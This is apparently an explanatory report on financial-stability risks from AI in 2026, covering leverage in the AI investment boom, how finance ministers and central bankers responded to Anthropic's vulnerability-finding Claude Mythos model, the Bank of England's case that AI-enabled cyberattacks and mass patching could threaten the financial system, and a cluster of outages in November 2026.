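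These funds were already under some strain for other reasons. In the first half of 2026, many investors asked for their money back, and several funds open to ordinary investors limited withdrawals. Such limits protect a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but they can frighten investors in similar funds into asking for their money while they still can.

Progress in AI also threatens private credit funds, because they have lent heavily to software companies, whose subscriptions used to look like a dependable source of income. Customers may cancel those subscriptions if an AI agent can write or replace the software. In early 2026, new AI models led investors to reassess the prospects of software companies, and the Bank cited this as an example of how progress in AI can cause losses in other industries.

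Lending to both software companies and AI companies protects a fund much less than owning shares in both would. If AI succeeds, the software companies suffer and the AI companies thrive, and if AI disappoints, the reverse happens. Shareholders are reasonably well protected because their gains on one side can be large enough to cover losses on the other. But a lender to a hugely successful AI company still gets back only the loan and the interest. Lenders could even lose on both sides if capable but very cheap models ruin software companies and leave AI developers with little profit.

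### How borrowed money forces sales

Investors have also borrowed to buy the shares. Hedge funds' share-trading balances with prime brokers, the parts of banks that lend to them and handle their trades, rose by around 40% in the year to mid-2026, according to the Bank. In recent months the funds had also become more concentrated in particular industries, such as chip making. The Federal Reserve found that hedge fund leverage in the United States was the highest since its data began in 2013.

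When prices fall, leverage forces these funds to sell, as it did the bond funds in the herding example. Suppose a fund holds 100 of AI shares, bought with 20 of its own money and 80 of debt. A 10% fall halves its own money to 10, and it must sell 40 of shares, leaving 50, to return to its original leverage. If the fund had started with 50 of debt, it would need to sell only 10, and with no debt it would not need to sell any.

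If many funds sell at once and the price falls another 5%, the first fund's remaining 50 of shares is worth 47.5. Its own money shrinks to 7.5, and it must sell another 10. If the shares had instead fallen by more than 20% before the fund could sell, its lender would have lost money too.

Real funds have more room than this, because some keep spare cash and a lender may tolerate a higher ratio for a while. But lenders often become stricter when markets are falling, which forces funds to sell more. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reported that the Bank described the same kind of feedback in hedge funds' bets on government bonds.

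Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which are popular with ordinary investors, must sell shares when prices fall. A fund that promises twice the daily return of a group of shares holds $200 of those shares for every $100 its investors put in. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $180 and the investors' stake is worth $80, so the fund must sell $20 of shares to get back to twice that stake. In the United States these funds held only about $200bn in mid-2026, against $15tn in share funds that don't borrow. They can therefore deepen a one-day fall in share prices, but they seem too small to cause a financial crisis by themselves.

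More seriously, hedge funds that need cash after losing money on AI shares may sell government bonds, because these are usually the quickest assets to sell. If many funds do so, the result can be a fire sale of government bonds.

### Would a crash break the banks?

Bank of England staff examined a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounts for about 50% of that fall, and the direct effect of lower share prices for about 36%.

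The Bank concluded that British banks could withstand it because they had passed stress tests at least as severe. The Bank also judged that a fall in share prices "in isolation" was unlikely to threaten Britain's financial stability directly.

The scenario is some of the most useful evidence on this question, but in it the markets for British and American government bonds keep working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could be more serious if they did not. Governments may also have less room to help than usual. Investors currently expect AI to raise economic growth and make public debts easier to repay, so disappointment about AI could push up governments' borrowing costs just as tax revenue falls.

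### The fall in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an American stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

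In the week before the Bank published its November report, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4tn in market value, though prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar. An index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On 4 December another drop left the Nasdaq at 24,187, slightly below its close on 5 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

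Some of what officials had described did happen. The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified market moves by reducing their borrowing. Similar selling contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, as did fiscal and political uncertainty in France. But the trouble spread very little. The British government bond market functioned well, with normal gaps between buying and selling prices, and the Bank judged that the British financial system had been resilient.

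Lenders did not appear to panic either. In the Federal Reserve's November report, the extra interest on bonds from financially strong companies had barely changed since the spring, and had risen only slightly for riskier ones. The report came out on 13 November, before the $4tn week, so it doesn't show how lenders reacted to the later falls.

The episode is moderately reassuring, because losses of trillions of dollars did not cause a financial crisis even though hedge fund leverage was near record levels. But the fall in the technology index was only 12%, compared with 45% in the Bank's scenario, and most of the AI debt is so new that many borrowers have not yet had to repay or refinance it.

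### The case against alarm

One reason to think the warnings are overstated is that the main AI companies have so far been profitable, whereas many companies in the dot-com bubble had hardly any revenue. The IMF said these profits had eased the pressure on valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). Over the year before the Federal Reserve's November report, expected earnings rose faster than American share prices, though shares remained expensive by historical standards.

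The biggest borrowers are also unusually strong financially. Most hyperscalers have little debt for their size and high credit ratings, and investors have readily bought their bonds. These companies can also sell shares, as Alphabet did in the second quarter of 2026 to raise almost $85bn. Shareholders can absorb losses without any company defaulting, so lenders are safer when shareholders finance more of the boom.

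Banks entered this period with large reserves against losses. The Federal Reserve found American banks' capital close to historic highs, and the ECB judged that euro-area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets. According to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*, the Bank accompanied its warnings in December 2025 with the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis. The cut suggests that officials did not expect an imminent banking crisis.

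These are good arguments, but some are getting weaker. The hyperscalers' spare cash is shrinking as they build, so they depend more on being able to borrow. Some of the AI industry's revenue comes from the circular deals, which makes past profits a less reliable guide. Banks with little direct exposure to AI still lend to hedge funds and private credit funds that may have a lot, and the ECB said losses could reach banks through those links.

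The boom may also be raising interest rates for everyone. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone had issued almost $220bn of bonds by August 2026, and buyers were demanding higher returns to take on so much new debt, according to Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months*. The Bank said more cautiously in November that AI investment "may be contributing" to higher rates. Government borrowing and the energy shock were also pushing rates up, so it is hard to say how much of the rise is due to AI.

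### When would a correction become a crisis?

Whether a market fall causes a financial crisis depends less on its size than on who bears the losses. Between 2000 and 2002 the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value. The American economy went through a mild recession, but the banking system kept working, largely because shareholders who had not borrowed took much of the loss. In 2008 mortgage losses did far more damage, because they fell on banks and funds that had borrowed heavily and had to keep renewing short-term loans.

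Much of the money behind the AI boom still comes from shareholders and company profits, as in the dot-com boom, but a growing part comes from leveraged investors and lenders whose exposure is hard to trace. The telecoms boom of the 1990s may be a closer comparison. The Federal Reserve thought that the pace of AI investment could soon exceed that of the telecoms boom. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cables, and many went bankrupt when demand fell short. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Lenders took heavy losses, but no general banking crisis followed.

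By the IMF's definition, a crisis is systemic only if it damages financial services themselves. A crash that only made AI shareholders poorer, stopped work on data centres and caused a recession would be very costly but not systemic. The clearest sign of a systemic crisis would be a sound company with no connection to AI being unable to borrow. Earlier signs could include banks taking large losses on loans to hedge funds, private credit funds blocking withdrawals on a large scale, or government bonds becoming hard to sell.

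## How did finance ministers and central bankers respond to Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. Within three weeks, ministers or central bankers in North America, Europe and Asia had warned that it or similar models could help attackers break into banks.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a general-purpose model that could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release this version to the public, and said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such models to everyone. Instead, it gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain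 critical software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. JPMorgan was the only bank among the named partners.

The announcement warned that the consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe, and officials would repeat this warning. Most officials outside the United States had no way to check it themselves. Britain was an exception because its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. City AM's *Bank of England* reported that, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan, the institute had found Mythos the most capable model it had ever tested.

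### The meeting at the US Treasury

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg first reported the meeting two days later, and its updated account is *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

Most of the details come from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending themselves. They also said the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned, and that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Some interpreted Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk rather than the Trump administration's quarrel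 with Anthropic. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting to Fox News, saying that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent had briefed them on the cyber risks, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He spoke of "a sense of urgency" and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentioned talks with US officials but attributed the delay to the need for safeguards. Both explanations could be true, though Hassett's gives the government a larger role in the decision.

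Bessent gave his own account of the meeting on 13 April, in an interview that Semafor's *Bessent* (2026) published in full. He said the press had "overdramatized" the meeting, and that it was convenient because the executives happened to be in Washington. But when the interviewer asked what worried him, he said risk consisted of probability and severity, and that in cyber "both got worse". The interviewer reminded him that he had warned in Dallas a few weeks earlier about cyber incidents disrupting banks and payment systems, so his concern predated the Mythos announcement.

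People familiar with the talks later said that Treasury Secretary Bessent took a more active role in AI policy after financial institutions raised the danger to the Federal Reserve's payment systems (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*). One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283tn in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives could not handle all of that.

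### A warning about a company the Treasury had dropped

On 2 March, five weeks before the meeting, Bessent had announced that the Treasury was "terminating all use of Anthropic products", including Claude (Salcedo, *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says*, 2026). President Trump had ordered the whole government to stop using them after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for military purposes without conditions. Bessent wrote that no private company would "dictate the terms of our national security" (AFP, *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech*, 2026). By April the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was challenging the label in court.

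When Semafor asked whether he would now work with Anthropic, Bessent answered "Of course" and described the dispute as a specific issue between the company and the Pentagon. A department can stop buying a product and still warn banks about what others might do with it. If anything, the dispute makes the warning more credible, because the administration had little reason to advertise the abilities of a company it was fighting in court.

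However, at least one government agency, the National Security Agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos by early May, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*.

### Georgieva's warning and the spring meetings

In a television interview on 12 April (CBS News, *Full transcript*, 2026), the interviewer raised the Treasury meeting and asked Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, why officials were scared. Georgieva replied that cyber risks had been "growing exponentially" and that the world did not have the ability "to protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks". Countries use that system to exchange currencies and pay one another. She said that "time is not our friend on this one" and wanted more attention to guardrails and more cooperation between central banks.

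AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026) summarised the IMF chief's remarks as a warning that the system was not prepared for AI's rapidly escalating risks. Her own words were narrower, because they concerned cyberattacks and not AI in general, but also bleaker, because she described an inability to protect the system at all against a massive attack.

The IMF and World Bank spring meetings began in Washington the next day. Journalists disagreed about how much attention Mythos got there. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) said it dominated the discussions, and Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) gave a similar impression. Two days after that report, Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) said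 that the war dominated the talks and Mythos added "a layer of dread". The last account is probably the most accurate, given the size of the energy shock ministers were dealing with.

Bailey made the most quoted remark of the week at Columbia University in New York on 14 April. He said events in the Gulf had seemed to be the latest challenge, until the news that Anthropic might be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He went on to treat it as an open question how far the model could identify vulnerabilities in other systems that attackers could exploit. He had listed the two surprises without comparing them, but City AM reported the remark as a suggestion that Mythos threatened the world economy as much as the war did.

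Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, told Bloomberg Television that if Mythos "falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. She also said there was no framework "to actually mind those things", according to PYMNTS's *Financial Officials Sound Alarm About Anthropic's Banking Risk*.

Accounts of the ministers' private discussions are less certain. Two unnamed sources told Bloomberg that G7 finance chiefs had discussed the need for an international framework for governing AI, but without clear next steps. Noonan and Hertzberg (2026) reported in *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* that the Financial Stability Board had also begun gathering information about Mythos from its members.

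### The dispute over access

In Europe, the argument soon turned to who could use the model. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He was objecting that European banks could not use the model to look for their own weaknesses, while their American rivals could.

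Euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos on 4 May. Before the meeting, Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said publicly that Europe had to "ensure our companies have access to these models" and should consider using laws such as its AI Act. According to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026), officials complained during the meeting that Europeans were assessing the risk based on rumours. Afterwards, the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, confirmed that the European Commission was in contact with Anthropic and said he wanted European companies to be able to test their resilience. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Greek minister who chairs the group, said frontier models "may soon present challenges of a potentially systemic nature", according to Bloomberg's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos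 flaws* (2026).

The White House was also an obstacle to wider access. The Next Web reported that it opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more organisations. On 29 May, Bailey told Bloomberg TV that British banks still had no access. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", Reuters reported.

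Large American banks were already rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, while euro-area banks could not run the same search, according to Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*. The case for wider access is that attackers who obtained a similar model might find the flaws in European systems before the banks did.

The case against wider access is that every new user creates another way for the model to leak. A report of unauthorised access to Mythos had alarmed Indian officials by late April, according to Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026). Banks without access also got some of the benefit, because when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux patch a flaw that Mythos found, every bank that installs the update is safer. But an excluded bank cannot use Mythos to search for flaws in the software it wrote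 itself or in the ways it has connected its systems.

Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said in May that banks should prepare despite the dispute. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," he said, arguing that it made preparation more urgent.

Georgieva, who had talked about weak defences in April, described the worst possible outcome in Brussels in June. She said Mythos was "just the beginning" and that in the wrong hands its abilities "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos can be used to*. She didn't say how likely that was, although in the same appearance she called an AI investment bust "low probability, very high impact".

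Her practical points got less attention than the word "destroy". She said patching costs money, so governments should budget for it. She also said rich countries needed to help poorer ones defend themselves, because attackers would look for the weakest link in an interconnected system. She noted that there was no world cybersecurity organisation and found it hard to imagine one in the current political climate. Her concern about poorer countries shows a limit of the European demand, since access for Frankfurt and Madrid would have done little for a poorer country's central bank with few security engineers.

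That month the Commerce Department restricted the model further, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its consumer equivalent, Fable, and both returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Euro-area banks still had no access to Mythos a week later. On 6 October, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic expanded a programme that lets qualifying security professionals apply for its most capable models, including a newer version of Mythos.

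### Seven descriptions of the same model

The table compares what authorities said between April and July 2026. "Access" means access to Mythos itself. Officials in some countries did not say publicly whether they had access.

| Authority | Main risk named | Tone | Remedy proposed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More likely and more severe cyberattacks on banks | Urgent in anonymous accounts, relaxed in Bessent's public remarks | Prepare banks, work with AI companies | Government and some large banks |
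| Britain | Attackers exploiting flaws in many systems | Vivid at first, then practical | International testing before wide release, sharing of findings | AI Security Institute, but not banks by late May |
| Euro area | Attacks on banks and payments, and a disadvantage against American rivals | Alarmed and frustrated | Access to the model, faster patching | None for banks by early July |
| Canada | AI that exposes and exploits flaws | Measured | Lasting plans for a series of such models | Not stated |
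| Japan | Attacks that spread quickly to markets and confidence | Urgent, but open about what was unknown | Working group of banks, technology firms and officials | Information through the US, direct access not stated |
| India | Attackers turning software flaws into weapons | Very alarmed about the threat, confident about the banks | Shared intelligence, better specialists, fast reporting | Not stated |
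| Singapore | Faster attacks that worsen an existing risk | Calm in Parliament, sharper from the bank supervisor | Basic security, done urgently | None in May |

Canada's finance officials were among the first to meet their country's banks about Mythos, on 10 April. A week later Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said the world needed to "come to grips" with models of this kind (Lord, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks*). He stressed that Mythos was not a one-off and that nobody yet knew its full implications. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it a "test case" for how governments react to new technologies. Neither predicted how Mythos would affect the financial system.

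Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister for both finance and financial supervision, gave the fullest explanation of why Mythos was a matter for finance ministers. She said on 24 April that the financial system is highly interconnected and works in real time, so an attack could quickly affect markets and confidence. Cyberattacks on Japanese manufacturers and logistics companies had caused serious trouble, she said, but had not made people doubt the financial system. In the official translation, published in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she calls Mythos "a threat that is already upon us". Yamazaki, reporting for Reuters, translated the phrase as "a crisis that is already at hand", which is stronger because a crisis suggests that the damage has begun.

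Katayama also doubted whether governments could restrict such models at all, since future ones might be free for anyone to download. In May, after meeting Bessent in Tokyo, she said that China could catch up within six months or a year and that Western partners had to coordinate. According to the Financial Services Agency, Bessent told her that the Treasury had made "considerable progress" on protocols with the leading AI companies, and she expected the US to share information.

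In India, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman told banks that the threat was "unprecedented" and asked them to set up a joint response mechanism, as News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reported. Banks were also to share intelligence about attacks with the government's computer emergency team in real time. But she called the banks resilient, according to New Kerala's *FM Sitharaman Warns of 'Unprecedented' Risks from Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

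Singapore's government disagreed with much of this. On 5 May, its digital ministry told Parliament that Mythos was "part of a continuum rather than a step change" (MDDI, 2026). It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable cyber abilities and was more widely available, and that freely downloadable models would probably match them within months. The ministry considered AI-enabled cyberattacks "an amplification of an existing systemic risk". If that was right, Europe's ministers were asking for the wrong thing, or for something less valuable than they thought. Both their banks and attackers could have started looking for flaws with a model that was already on sale.

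### Why did the descriptions differ?

Singapore offers the best test of whether an official's mandate affects their tone, because two of its authorities described the same threat. The digital ministry, which is responsible for every industry, sounded calm. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, sounded somewhat more worried, as one would expect. In April it told banks to "redouble efforts" on security (Malay Mail, 2026), and in July it and the banks' association called the abilities of frontier AI "a serious cause for concern" (MAS and ABS, 2026).

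Differences in mandate do not fully explain why central banks responded differently. The ECB and the Bank of England both supervise banks. On 7 July, the ECB gave its banks until the end of October to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks. Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible but said of the Bank of England's own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts". The contrast seems to reflect different supervisory habits more than a difference in how seriously the two institutions took the threat.

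Whether officials had access to Mythos explains what they asked for better than how worried they sounded. European ministers lacked the model and demanded it. Singapore lacked it too but stayed calm, even after the American export controls, when MDDI (2026) said that capable models were already available for most purposes and that it would work with several suppliers. Britain's government had tested Mythos, yet the governor of Britain's central bank used the most vivid image.

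The United States had options that other countries lacked because Anthropic is based there. Anthropic briefed American officials before the announcement, and they could influence who else received the model. Bessent could therefore treat Mythos partly as a matter to sort out with a domestic company, while other ministers had to ask for information. It is hard to say whether this also led him to play down the alarm, because only the United States hosts Anthropic and it differs from the other countries in many other ways.

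Growth policy is a plausible reason for Bessent's relaxed tone, but it cannot explain much of the difference between him and his counterparts, because nearly all of them wanted growth from AI just as much. In June he said his task was to find a balance between innovation and safety that would preserve America's lead over China. At a G20 meeting in August he argued for lighter financial regulation, but he was objecting to rules written after the 2008 crisis and their effect on small banks, according to Axios' *Bessent calls for less regulation to help small banks* (2026). Katayama said Japan had to "prevail in the battle over AI" in the same remarks in which she called the threat already present, and Pierrakakis wanted rules that supported "both stability and competitiveness".

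The date and setting of each statement probably mattered at least as much. Bailey spoke at a university a week after the announcement. Singapore's minister gave a prepared answer to Parliament three weeks later, when a model with comparable abilities was already widely available.

### What changed in official language

Six days before Mythos was announced, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden had judged the systemic risk from advanced AI by how far financial firms had adopted it. The Bank's 2025 report on AI had placed cyber threats last of its four areas of risk. Both described a danger that grew mainly as banks used more AI. After the announcement, officials described a danger to every bank, including those that used no AI, because only the attacker needed to have it.

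Officials also began to describe the risk as current. Breeden had described it as still to come, but three weeks later Katayama described a threat that had already arrived. In May, Pierrakakis called the risk "potentially systemic". In July, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for such risks, said more plainly that these developments were "a source of systemic risks to the financial system". It warned that large cyber disruptions could cause runs on banks or countries that looked less secure.

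Before Mythos, officials had mostly advised banks to control their models and watch their suppliers. Afterwards, their proposals focused more on the AI companies. European ministers wanted a say in who could use a company's unreleased product. The Bank of England has no power over when an AI company releases a model, but Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* says the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models "before wider deployment".

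The change was smaller in the United States. Speaking on the day of the ECB's letter, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman focused on responsible adoption and asked for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI. Cyberattacks were also not a new topic, since the Financial Stability Board had included them in its 2024 list of AI risks.

Most officials also hedged their claims. Nagel said only that Mythos "appears capable" of quickly finding and exploiting flaws in banks' software, according to Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026). Katayama assumed that a much more capable attacker would cause prolonged disruption, but said the authorities did not yet know where or how the disruption would happen.

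## Why do they say AI-enabled cyberattacks threaten the whole financial system, and how good is the evidence?

Hackers have attacked banks for decades without causing a financial crisis, so officials who call AI-enabled attacks a systemic risk have to explain what has changed. Bailey (2026) gave an explanation in a letter of 9 July to Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee. The Financial Policy Committee had set out the same reasoning at greater length that week in the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report*. Bailey then presented it to the G20 in a letter of 28 August, which the Financial Stability Board (2026) published three days later.

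This is one assessment published three times. Bailey chairs both bodies, and the phrase "speed, scale and economics" appears in all three texts.

### From a software flaw to a bank run

The argument starts with frontier models' ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than people can. This could mean more attacks, less warning of each one, and a wider range of people able to attempt them. Banks can use the same models for defence, but the FPC thought attackers might still gain more. An attacker needs only one flaw that a bank has missed, while the bank has to deal with many more, including flaws in software it bought from someone else.

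Many banks share suppliers, so one flaw can expose all of them on the same day. A supplier may not have enough staff to help every customer at once. It may also shut the service down as a precaution, which would cut the banks off much as an attack would. The FPC worried about simultaneous disruption to payments, trading, and the clearing and settlement systems that complete trades. It included energy and telecoms among the shared dependencies, since banks need a network connection to make payments.

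The last step is a loss of confidence. In the first hours of a large incident, nobody may know which banks are in trouble, so customers may withdraw money from sound ones too. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* described a worse case from Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of major threats. In that scenario, attackers overwrite data in financial infrastructure, and the systems could take years to restore. People stop trusting their account balances and withdraw money on a large scale.

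In his August letter, Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that he wanted them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding everything on empty machines. He also told governments that many countries lacked safeguards for developing and releasing advanced models, and that closing those gaps should be a global priority.

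The evidence is better for some steps than for others. Tests and a large number of real patches support the first. Ordinary technical failures, such as the Amazon outage of October 2025, have shown that problems at one supplier can interrupt many firms. Loss of confidence is the most speculative step. In January 2023, criminals attacked ION, a supplier of software for trading derivatives, and some banks and brokers had to process trades by hand. That November, an attack on the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, disrupted the settlement of US government bond trades. Neither attack led to a run on banks, but they also didn't wipe out account records at several large banks, so they provide little evidence about the Risk Register's worst case.

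### The FPC's three scenarios

The FPC thought the outcome would depend on how much better AI becomes at attacking, how quickly attackers get hold of it, and how quickly firms learn to find and fix flaws. It used three scenarios to explore this.

| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to attack | No rapid gains | Improves, but cannot reliably beat well-defended targets on its own | Improves rapidly |
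| Defenders | Adapt quickly enough | Large firms adapt, many others lag | Adapt too slowly |
| Backlog of unfixed flaws | Roughly stable | Not the main problem | Rises sharply |
| Main danger | Constant strain, with some outages from patching | Trouble at a shared supplier hits many firms | A system-wide cyber event |

The best and worst cases also differ in how quickly attackers get dangerous capabilities. These spread slowly in the best case, but in the worst case attackers get them quickly, either because someone leaks a closed model or because open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run, catch up with closed ones.

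The middle case is the most useful for a bank's managers because in it the large banks do most things right, but several banks still lose the same service when a small software supplier or a telecoms company fails. A supervisor who checked only whether each large bank was ready would miss this risk.

The worst case needs three things to go wrong, but they are connected, so it is more likely than if they were independent. Very fast progress in AI would give attackers better tools and also leave banks less time to adapt. Bailey did not give Hillier any odds for the scenarios, and the committee called them only indicative.

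Even in the best case, firms might come to depend on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their flaws, which would add a new kind of supplier concentration. The FPC also expected much more frequent patching in every scenario, and more errors as a result.

### How defence alone could cause trouble

Bailey wrote that a larger flow of vulnerabilities "still could become a source of systemic risk" even if nobody exploited them. This claim is less familiar than the rest of his argument and easier to check.

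To fix a software flaw, a bank's staff have to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, and obtain or write a repair. Then they have to test the repair and install it on systems that customers are using. Old software and outside suppliers slow all of this down. When the number of flaws jumps, the bank can leave more of them unfixed or hurry and make more mistakes.

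For example, a firm that can fix 100 flaws a week will keep up if it learns of 80 a week. If that number rises to 160, the backlog will grow by 60 a week and reach 1,560 after 26 weeks. If the firm fixes flaws in the order it learns of them, one found at that point will wait more than 15 weeks. Even if the number then falls back to 80, the firm will reduce the backlog by only 20 a week and need another 78 weeks to clear it.

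Now suppose the firm keeps pace by cutting its testing. If one patch in 500 used to cause an outage, 80 patches a week meant an outage about every six weeks. With 160 patches a week and one in 250 causing an outage, the firm has one about every 11 days. If hundreds of firms install the same faulty patch, they may all fail together, as many firms did after the CrowdStrike update in 2024.

The number of software patches has risen. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The Stack (2026) reported that by September Microsoft had already issued more patches in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, according to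 *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

The illustration exaggerates in one way, by treating every flaw as equally urgent. A security researcher told Reuters in November that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 vulnerabilities that became public in 2026. A firm that could identify that 1.4% in advance could tolerate a long backlog. But nobody knows exactly which flaws attackers will choose, and AI may let them exploit more.

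It's also unclear how long the surge will last. Bailey told firms to plan for it as a "sustained feature" of the threat. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini he hoped discoveries would peak and then decline as companies fixed the underlying problems. Old software contains a finite number of flaws, which supports Steinhauer's hope, but companies keep writing new software, and each better model may find flaws the last one missed.

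### The outages of November 2026

Four months after Bailey's letter, a cluster of outages seemed to prove him right. The table follows the account in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Its later columns show who, if anyone, specifically blamed security patches.

| Date | Organisation | Cause given | Who blamed security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
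| 11 November | Microsoft | Hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer | Nobody specifically |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Network malfunction | Nobody specifically |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware systems | A senator's office and anonymous sources |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage, with no further explanation | Nobody specifically |
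| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | Nobody specifically |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue | Nobody specifically |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | The director of national intelligence |

The NSA case is the clearest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after patching. The patches followed an October alert about flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

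The evidence on the banks is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the week's "banking outages", which hit JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report, based on anonymous sources, that Wall Street executives had told members of Congress much the same. JPMorgan publicly mentioned only a software bug, but a bad patch can introduce a bug, so the two accounts could both be true. Banks may also prefer to blame patching, since rushing to fix dangerous flaws looks better than making an ordinary mistake.

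Microsoft's outage is often grouped with these, but the company said it was not caused by AI or agents, and it never explained what its network fix was for. Apple's update may not have been related to security either. Several experts told Reuters that the outages as a group were probably linked to hurried patching, but they inferred this from the general surge in patches and offered no inside knowledge of the individual failures.

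The episode supports the claim that mass patching causes outages. A senior official confirmed one case, and several cases at banks are plausible. The episode gives much less support to the claim that such outages could become systemic. JPMorgan's problem affected other banks, and regulators contacted lenders to check that it was contained and was not an attack, but JPMorgan then resolved it and payments continued.

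The government and the affected companies found no sign that a cyberattack caused the outages. Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but it was unclear who they were, and nobody publicly tied the breach to AI.

### What the AI Security Institute tested

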